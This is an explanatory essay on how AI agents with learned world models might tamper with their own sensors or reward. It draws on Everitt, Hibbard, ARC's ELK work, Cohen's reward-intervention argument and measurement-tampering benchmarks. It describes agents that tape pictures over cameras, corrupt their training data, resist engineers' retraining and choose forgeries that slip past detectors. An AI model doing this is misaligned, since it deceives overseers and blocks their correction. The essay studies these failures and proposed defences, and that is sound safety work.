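A belief-based reward $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$ depends on the model's belief state $B_t$ instead of the observation, where $\Theta^R$ specifies the reward function. Observations affect the reward only through what the model infers from them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this solves the tampering problem if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If it misclassifies some belief states, the agent may gain by entering them.

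A belief state can't reveal anything that the history leaves open, and training on prediction encourages a model to represent task progress only if some possible observation would reveal it. Such an observation is possible in the grid, because all the fakes disappear if the agent tries to add a fifth. No observation would reveal progress in the room with the permanent picture, so a merged belief state can persist there.

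Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. The agent then has a reason to produce histories that show whether it did, for example by keeping its lens unobstructed. This is good advice if "clear" means close to certain, but a lower standard can have the opposite effect, as the calculation with thresholds shows.

### When the model changes after the tampering

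So far the model has stayed fixed, but many agents keep training their models on new data, and tampering changes that data. Suppose the agent's model tracks the picture today, the agent tapes up a permanent picture, and the next round of training produces a merged model. From then on, the agent's belief state will indicate that a diamond is present.

Whether the agent has a reason to bring this about depends on which model it uses to judge the future. Let $\phi_k$ be the encoder at the present time $k$, and $\phi_t$ the encoder the agent will have at a later time $t$. The agent could maximise either of

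$$\sum_{t>k} \mathbb{E}\big[R(\phi_k(h_t))\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t>k} \mathbb{E}\big[R(\phi_t(h_t))\big]$$

The sum on the left uses the present model to evaluate every future history, while the sum on the right uses the model in use at the time of each history.

Suppose the agent takes one action and then waits, receiving a reward at the end of each of ten days. After the first day, its engineers retrain the model, and the new model represents the picture and a real diamond as the same state. Fetching is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 whether the agent uses its present model for all ten days or the model in place on each day. Taping is worth 0 under the present model. Under the model in place on each day, it is worth 0 on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9, so the agent prefers to tape. The agent therefore gains by corrupting its own training data, even though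 it began with an accurate belief state and a reward only for real diamonds.

Hibbard avoids this by judging the future with the present model. Hibbard explained the idea in 2013 with the example of drug addiction. His model of the world tells him that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop caring about his health and his wife. Since he cares about them now, he counts that change of motives as a loss. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he writes this as a utility function with two arguments:

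$$u_{proc}(h_m, h) = proc(\lambda(h_m))(h)$$

The first argument, $h_m$, is the history up to time $m$, when the agent plans. The function $\lambda$ picks the model that best explains that history, and $proc$ applies the designer's goal to the model. The second argument, $h$, is a possible longer history to be scored. While planning, the agent varies $h$ but keeps $h_m$ fixed, so no plan can score higher by changing the model used for scoring.

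The agent's first model will be inaccurate in many ways, so it should not be frozen forever. If the agent has never taped anything to its lens, its present model may be the merged one, and only later data could correct it. Hibbard therefore wants the agent to keep relearning its model, perhaps at every step. He acknowledges that this can conflict with the agent's current utility function, since an agent maximising that function may calculate that it would do better by removing the updates from its own program.

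Hibbard first divides the work between two agents. One observes the world and learns a model but takes no actions, while simpler agents supply the actions it needs to learn from. The second starts acting only when the designers consider the model accurate enough. This gives the second agent a better start, but it still needs updates. A later chapter proposes an agent that learns to predict its own values from experience, with the updates included. He argues that this makes the agent less likely to interfere with the updates, but concedes that he has no proof that it would keep to its designers' intention.

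Everitt and colleagues also have the agent judge the future by its present model. A new model can make the agent prefer different actions even though nothing in the world has changed, because it may encode the same belief in different numbers. They call this time-inconsistency (TI), and they distinguish two ways of planning with the present model. In one, a TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will follow from its later model. According to Claim 8, such an agent may have an incentive to preserve its present model. It could also protect its goal by ensuring that every model update comes with a matching update to the reward function.

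A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its future actions with its present model. It uses that model to predict the sequence of belief states each policy would produce, scores those states with its present reward function, and picks the policy with the highest expected total. Claim 9 is that this agent has no incentive to influence its later models. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

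Both ways of planning have drawbacks. Suppose the present model is the merged one and the engineers want to retrain it on better data. A TI-considering agent may have an incentive to stop them, because its successor would no longer collect pictures. A TI-ignoring agent would let them retrain it, but it also has no reason to protect a good model from bad data. If a picture accidentally falls across its lens and the next round of training merges the two cases, the agent will then judge by the merged model and prefer to tape. Judging by the present model removes the agent's motive to corrupt it, but the model can still become corrupted in other ways.

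### Planners that aim at a goal image

Some current systems have a reward of the kind that does collapse. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on internet-scale video and a planner built on it, V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm. The designer supplies an image of the desired result. The encoder turns each image into a latent state separately, without using earlier frames. A second network, $P$, predicts the latent state that would follow from a sequence of actions, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

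$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $z_k$ and $z_g$ are the latent states of the current image and the goal image, and $s_k$ is a reading of the arm's position. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

The planner compares a predicted image with the goal image, so this is still a reward on the image, in a different format. A better predictor wouldn't help. The predictor uses earlier frames and actions, but even a perfect one would predict that if the robot put a photograph of the goal scene in front of the camera, the next frame would match the goal image. The planner would then score that plan as almost perfect. In the idealised world of the Gaussian theorem, a goal image gave the agent no credit for sliding its camera, because the rest of the scene no longer matched. That protection fails here because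 a photograph of the whole goal scene matches every part of the goal image.

The robot in these experiments could not have tried this. Its camera stood apart from the arm, each planned action moved the gripper at most about 13 centimetres, and the planner looked only one action ahead in the reported comparison. After training on less than 62 hours of robot video, the robot reached target positions in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%, but the cup and box tasks required a series of intermediate goal images. Covering the lens with a suitable photograph would take a much longer plan, so the main obstacle to tampering is currently the robot's limited planning ability, which researchers are trying to improve.

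Later planners use the same type of goal. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) minimises the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and that of the goal image. *UniJEPA* (2026) sums the distances over all predicted steps. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that distance reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another. This makes planning easier, but the planner still compares the predicted state with a goal state. The first two planners keep the encoder fixed after training, so new images can't corrupt it. But a fixed encoder that receives only images will still give a perfect picture of a scene the same latent state as the scene itself.

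*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) explicitly assumes, in its formal setting, that the agent can always recover its true state from a single observation. A reward on the image would then be as good as a reward on the state. The assumption fails when a picture is taped over the lens.

These goals appear sensitive to small changes in an image. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) studied LeWorldModel, a planner of this type, on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. A barely visible change to the goal image cut the planner's success rate from 87% to 32%. The block's position also accounted for 99% of the squared latent distance between pairs of scenes, so a forged image that showed the block in the right place might remove most of the latent distance to the goal even if it got other details wrong. However, an outside attacker made the changes in this study,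 and they made the planner perform worse.

A planner can also exploit its model without touching a sensor. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that as a common search method refined its plans on released latent world models, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost stopped falling or rose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true dynamics imply the reverse, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The merged model of the room is exploitable in this sense because it ranks taping above fetching. The more usual errors show up when the agent carries out its plan and the next image differs from the prediction. If the picture is permanent, every later image matches the prediction, so the error stays hidden.

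### Agents with a reward predictor

Dreamer agents are closer to what Hibbard had in mind. *DreamTest* (2026) describes their model as a recurrent hidden state, which the network carries forward from step to step, combined with a random latent state. During training, one part of the model infers the latent state from the agent's observations, and another learns to predict it without the latest observation. The agent can then practise in imagined episodes, where the model generates latent states and predicts the reward for each.

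The reward predictor in such an agent receives a summary of the whole history, including the actions, so the collapse is avoidable, unlike when the goal depends on single images. The predictor could assign different rewards to a fetched diamond and a taped picture. Whether it does depends on whether the summary contains the difference and on what rewards the predictor learned from.

Dreamer also judges imagined futures by its present model, because its imagined episodes don't include any retraining. This is what Everitt and colleagues call TI-ignoring planning, so the agent shouldn't learn in imagination to corrupt its model. But Dreamer normally keeps training the model on the agent's latest experience, which would include any data from a covered camera.

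Training on reward might push the latent state towards whatever matters for the task. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports a related test on a reproduction of Dreamer 4, a later version built on a transformer. The researchers trained one copy further with a reward predictor, whose errors also adjusted the rest of the model, and another copy without it. The two copies reconstructed images practically equally well, at 35.68 and 35.67 decibels. This is only weak evidence about tampering, since a model could learn to keep track of a picture on its lens without producing better images.

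Two other papers, both from 2025, used Dreamer's predictions to detect changes. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* trained agents normally and then abruptly altered the simulation. The gap between predicted and actual observations revealed the change but not its cause. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* corrupted the agent's sensor readings and flagged images whose reconstruction error was more than five standard deviations from the normal average.

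Both methods look for events that the model failed to predict. If an agent with a good model tapes a picture over its own lens, the model will predict the picture. The prediction error may stay low, so either method could miss tampering that the agent planned.

### Experiments in which agents could tamper

In a well-known case of apparent tampering, recounted in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a robot gripper learned to position itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The image was misleading even though the gripper hadn't damaged the camera.

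*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied agents that could tamper with a homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for keeping an internal quantity at a satisfactory level. It proved that an agent can collect only a limited amount of this reward, but a standard learner still wireheaded it. The paper attributes the failure to the learning process rather than the optimal policy, so proving that a reward has a safe optimum may not be enough to stop a standard learner from tampering.

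In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents learned from internal rewards selected by an automated search. All 20 agents succeeded on a grid task that required finding a key and opening a door. When the researchers added a free reset action, only 4 of 20 succeeded, and the average area under the learning curve fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained on the task reward alone had scored 0.286, although with different random seeds. Late in training, the agents typically pressed reset more than 45 times per completed episode, but the paper describes this as weak evidence that they were pressing it for the reward.

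Neither study used a reward on the latent state of a learned world model. They show that the chance to tamper can keep an ordinary learner from doing its intended task, but not whether an agent like Dreamer would tape a picture over its camera if it could, or whether its choice would depend on the picture eventually falling off.

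## If the model registers the tampering, how can a reward be tied to the right variable?

Suppose training goes well, and the latent state of a robot's model has one variable, $D$, for a diamond in the room and another, $V$, for a diamond in the camera's view. Taping a picture of a diamond over the lens changes $V$ but not $D$. The designer still has to connect the reward to $D$, a step called binding. Hibbard left binding to a matching algorithm that he didn't describe. A common substitute is to label examples "diamond" or "no diamond" and train a small network to predict the labels from the latent state.

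### Labels that fit two variables

If nobody tampered with the camera in the labelled examples, $D$ and $V$ agree in all of them, and a reward on either one fits the labels perfectly. Which one the training picks can depend on something irrelevant, such as scale. Suppose one latent coordinate equals $D$ and another equals $3V$, because a model trained to predict images represents the view more strongly. A linear regression looks for weights $a$ and $b$ such that

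$$aD + b\,(3V) = \text{label}$$

Since $D = V$ in every example, any weights with $a + 3b = 1$ fit the data. A regression that penalises large weights picks $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, so the reward becomes $0.1D + 0.9V$. An empty room with a picture over the lens then gets a reward of 0.9. Adding more examples where $D = V$ would not change the weights, but one correctly labelled forgery would force $b$ to 0 and $a$ to 1.

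But the labeller has to recognise the forgery. If 5 out of 1,000 examples are forgeries that fooled the labeller, a reward on $V$ matches every label while a reward on $D$ disagrees with the five mistaken ones, so training favours $V$.

### The vault and the two reporters

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) posed the general problem, with sensor tampering as its motivating example. An AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond in a vault, and cameras film the diamond. A network called the predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. The system looks for actions after which the predicted video shows the diamond in place. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The predictor's latent state may represent the theft even though the predicted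 video doesn't show it.

ARC proposes training a second network, the reporter, which takes the predictor's latent state as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault. People supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters get all these answers right. The direct translator answers from whatever in the latent state corresponds to the diamond, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, so their answers differ only when that person would be wrong.

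*Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions, describes direct translation and the human simulator using two Bayes nets, one for the predictor and one for the person. A Bayes net is a diagram of how variables depend on one another. Direct translation maps the predictor's hidden variables onto the person's. The human simulator carries over only the observations and infers everything else within the person's net. ARC worries that a search for any mapping that fits the answers will find the simulator, especially if the two nets use very different variables to represent the world. For example, if the predictor tracks atoms and has no single variable for a diamond, translation may be long and complicated, while imitating a viewer may be fairly simple.

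Better labels are only a partial fix. If the labeller gets a second camera that can see behind the picture, the labels will be correct when a picture is used to fool the first camera. But a model that simulates a person with two cameras will fit those labels too, and it will fail when a forgery fools both cameras.

The human simulator needs only the predicted video, so one proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's latent state changes. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the latent state as a random seed. If a viewer would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter could answer "safe" in 90% of such cases, using some irrelevant digits of the latent state to choose which ones. Its answers would then be sensitive to the latent state but contain no more information about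 the diamond than the video does.

Another remedy is to penalise slow reporters. The predictor has already computed what happens to the diamond, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a human simulator has to infer it again from the video. According to an ARC passage quoted in a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, this works only if the training questions include hard enough inference problems and no other change to the human simulator saves even more time. The counterexample is a human simulator with a faster shortcut, which may be able to answer every question correctly from one predicted frame if all the training cases are easy.

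These counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but experiments are needed to find out whether an ordinary network would learn the bad reporter.

### Does the reward stand for the diamond or for itself?

A reporter can stop learning once its training ends, so it may happen to track either variable. An agent that keeps learning its goal from a reward signal, however, can run experiments to find out what the reward stands for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never separate the reward from what it stands for. If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

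Michael Cohen explains the argument with a magic box in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward $r_t$. Write $b_t$ for the number on the box and $c_t$ for the number the camera sees. Two models explain the agent's whole past equally well:

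$$\text{distal: } r_t = b_t \qquad\qquad \text{proximal: } r_t = c_t$$

The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the distal model is false. The agent can't receive 0.6 instead, because its reward always reaches it through the camera. An agent that then maximises $c_t$ no longer needs the box.

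The argument that an advanced agent would run this test rests on four assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what information is worth.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model.
- Testing the two models is cheap.

How the last two interact is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and the test takes one step. If the distal model is true, the agent earns nothing on that step. If the proximal model is true, the paper earns 1 on that step and on every later one. An agent that gives the proximal model probability $p$ and cares about the next $N$ steps gains by testing when

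$$0.4\,pN > 0.6\,(1-p)$$

The test is worthwhile for any agent that cares about at least 149 steps if $p = 0.01$, or at least about 1.5 million steps if $p$ is one in a million.

Two more assumptions lead to the paper's larger conclusion. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that an advanced agent would beat people in a contest over resources if winning is possible. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concludes that an agent satisfying all six assumptions would kill everyone to secure its reward. The ambiguity about the reward doesn't depend on these last two assumptions, which concern what the agent could achieve.

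Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. If an agent has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer and a memory cell. One of the podcast's hosts suggests creating a similar bias in a real-world agent by covering the camera several times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that this adds only a clause to the proximal model, which becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button that cancels it". The distal model stays as short as before. Enough training steps like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

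Alex Turner makes a different objection in a post that the interview discusses. Training uses reward to select among policies, and a policy selected this way need not aim at reward. Cohen replies that some agents have to learn what counts as success while they act. An agent dropped into one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with that evidence. The reply is convincing for agents that keep learning their goals, but less convincing for an agent whose reward function stays fixed after training, because what matters then is which variable the function was tied to in the first place.

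Cohen's essay also rejects the belief-based rewards of Everitt and colleagues. He argues that they work only in a known environment, which would require designers to write a perfect world model by hand. This seems too strong, because the agent can learn the model. But the designer still faces the binding problem of knowing which of the agent's belief states mean that the task is done.

Some agent designs also make the ambiguity harmless without resolving it. An agent that maximizes reward over only the next few steps has little reason to test which model is right. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by its worst outcome among the models the agent still considers plausible. With the numbers above, honest work earns 0.6 under both models, while holding up the paper earns 0 under the distal model. The pessimistic agent therefore works honestly as long as it considers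 both models plausible. If a piece of paper blew in front of the camera and the reward followed the paper, the agent would rule out the distal model, and its pessimism would no longer keep it from tampering.

### Asking for the usual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes defining the diamond's variable as whatever normally makes a diamond appear on camera, instead of looking for the variable directly. Researchers start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. They look for an explanation of how the network's weights produce the prediction "diamond" in those cases. When the network predicts a diamond in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies.

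Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the network predicts a diamond for input $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the usual reasons account for. In the room with one camera, $V$ is true if there is a diamond ($D$) or a picture over the lens ($T$). In the trusted cases, $T$ is always false, so only $D$ makes the view vary. Now take an empty room with a picture over the lens. If we reset $T$ to its usual value inside the model and recompute the prediction, the diamond vanishes from the view. $D$ therefore accounts for none of it, and the case is an anomaly.

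This goes further than checking for unusual inputs. In one of ARC's examples, a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but no longer because light is reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. ARC would count even an atom-for-atom replica as an anomaly, because careful engineering rather than ordinary stability would have preserved the arrangement.

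This method defines "diamond" by what causes the diamond to appear on camera in the trusted cases. If those cases are all easy, the method may raise false alarms. For example, if the diamond always lay untouched on its shelf in the trusted cases, and the robot now moves it to a stronger vault before a thief arrives, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason. The method may flag this success along with the forgeries. That error is safer than rewarding a forgery, but it could rule out the robot's best plans. An explanation that is too coarse can instead make the method miss forgeries. For example, "the camera shows what is in front of its lens" is true whether the camera is facing a diamond or a picture of one.

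In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and it thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. It also proposed simpler tests, including one in which a robot in a grid world pushes coloured rocks in front of two cameras and onto a pressure plate. ARC expected that training a classifier in the ordinary way would succeed there, because the human simulator would have no particular advantage. Success in such a world would therefore be weak evidence about harder ones, unless the successful method looks for the usual reason.

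### Trusted and untrusted examples

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this problem experimentally in language models. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted examples include "fake positives", where every measurement is positive although the outcome didn't occur. A detection method may use all the texts and measurements, and the labels showing which examples are trusted, but not the true outcomes of the untrusted examples.

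| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a list after a Python program runs | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the list | Programs built only from 29 easy templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | Three audits, whose results GPT-4 predicts | Stories in simple language |
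| Text properties | A passage meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version of the passage | A subset of the conditions, without look-alike edits |
| Function correctness | A function is correct | Results of its test cases | Functions of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the first dataset, a "robber" removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Earlier code has overwritten the other two checks so that they report a diamond.

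Roger and colleagues began by training a language model to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. Most of their methods then trained a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They compared these main approaches:

- The consistency probe learns to distinguish untrusted examples whose measurements disagree from trusted examples. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and the hope is that successful attempts look similar inside the model.
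- The dirtiness probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that the fakes will look stranger than the real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted examples where they are. It is a rough attempt to keep only the usual reason for a positive result.

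The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond dataset, the consistency probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe the best results as close to those of a probe trained on the true outcomes in one place, and as far below them in another. Performance was similar on kinds of tampering left out of training.

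The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the consistency probe did best but scored far below a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was nearly perfect. It beat the simple baselines on text properties, but no method beat them on function correctness. Roger and colleagues point out that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in those last two datasets, but they could not tell whether this explained the results.

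Training only on easy trusted cases can make a probe worse than chance. In the stories, probes trained this way scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. Some feature must have been correlated with success in the trusted stories but with tampering in the others. More trusted stories of the same type would probably have strengthened the error. The consistency probe avoids part of this problem because it also learns from untrusted examples, but it needs some in which the tampering fools only some of the sensors. If an agent tampers only when it can fool every sensor, the probe has nothing to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering by hand.

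The datasets were fixed, so no agent was trying to evade the detector. On the diamond dataset, the consistency probe let through 3.8% of the fakes when its threshold was set without using the true outcomes. If an agent could choose among 100 forgeries, each with an independent 3.8% chance of passing, there would be a 98% chance that at least one passed.

### An agent that may not surprise itself

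Everitt and Hutter's consistency-preserving agent, which learns its utility function from its reward signal, uses trusted cases in another way. It may take only actions that keep two predictions of the reward equal. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will report $r$ in state $s$, allowing for any tampering. The other prediction comes from the agent's beliefs about its goal:

$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_u C(u)\,[u(s) = r]$$

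The bracket is 1 if the utility function $u$ gives the state the value $r$, and 0 otherwise. In a state free of delusion, the two predictions should be equal.

Theorem 14 in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows that for any permitted action,

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reward signal has dropped out, so the agent judges states by what it believes about its goal now. To prove this, average the agent's later belief in $u$ over the rewards it might receive:

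$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)\sum_r [u(s) = r] = C(u)$$

The first step cancels $B(r \mid s)$ against $C(r \mid s)$, which is allowed only because they are equal. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

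The agent gets its initial beliefs $C(u)$ from a few states that the designers know to be free of delusion. In each of these states, setting $B(r \mid s)$ equal to $C(r \mid s)$ gives one linear equation per reward, and the agent solves the equations for $C(u)$. The number of trusted states must be at least the number of candidate utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. In the simulation, with ten candidates and seven rewards, two well-chosen states were enough.

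But adding more trusted states cannot show whether the reward depends on a diamond or on a report of one. Let $u_D$ be 1 when there is a diamond and $u_V$ be 1 when the sensors report a diamond. The two are equal in every trusted state, so the equations determine only the sum $C(u_D) + C(u_V)$. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a utility function that equals the reported reward fits all possible evidence. They suggest excluding such functions from the candidates or hoping that these functions start with a low probability.

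The condition on actions gives some protection even if $u_V$ remains a candidate. Suppose $u_D$ and $u_V$ are the only candidates and the agent considers taping a picture over the lens in an empty room. The sensor would then be certain to report 1, so $B(1 \mid s) = 1$. Only $u_V$ assigns this state a value of 1, so $C(1 \mid s) = C(u_V)$. The condition therefore forbids the taping unless the agent is already certain that $u_V$ is right.

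That depends on exact equality, which a learned model won't achieve. If the designers allowed a gap of five percentage points, an agent with 96% confidence in $u_V$ could use the tape. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much approximation their result allows, and prove it only for an agent that acts once. The candidates must also include $u_D$ as a function of the learned state. In a network with thousands of latent coordinates, somebody has to find the diamond's variable first, or the set of candidates has to be very large, which increases the number of trusted states the agent needs.

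### A sensor kept out of training

A designer can also keep one sensor out of training. Suppose the robot learns its reward from camera images and labels, without using a scale under the shelf. If the learned reward is high while the scale reads zero, the reward may be tied to the camera image instead of the diamond. The diamond's weight then helps define "diamond" without the designer needing to know where the model represents it. This check requires that the robot can't also falsify the scale's reading.

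The comparison is informative only if it includes some hard cases. Suppose 1% of episodes contain a forgery. If the designer checks 100 random episodes against the scale, there is a 37% chance that none contains a forgery. With 300 episodes, the chance falls to 5%. If the robot can tell which episodes the designer will check, it can forge only in the others, and even a thousand checks would find nothing.

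Once the designer trains the reward on the scale's readings, the scale is no longer held out. The reward may then track "the camera and the scale both indicate a diamond", which a glass replica of the right weight would satisfy. Roger and colleagues kept labelled tampering out of their trusted examples partly for this reason. Such labels would have to come from a held-out measurement, such as human judgment, and they wanted methods that would still work if that measurement could be fooled too.

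Commenters on *Prizes for ELK proposals* discuss having the model predict the readings of sensors that aren't there, since the robot can't tape over a camera that nobody has installed. For example, a designer could have the model predict what a jeweller's heat tester would show if somebody pressed it against the stone, and base the reward on that prediction. The model would have to learn to predict this from episodes in which somebody used the tester. If every stone tested in those episodes was a real diamond, the model would have no data on what the tester shows for glass.
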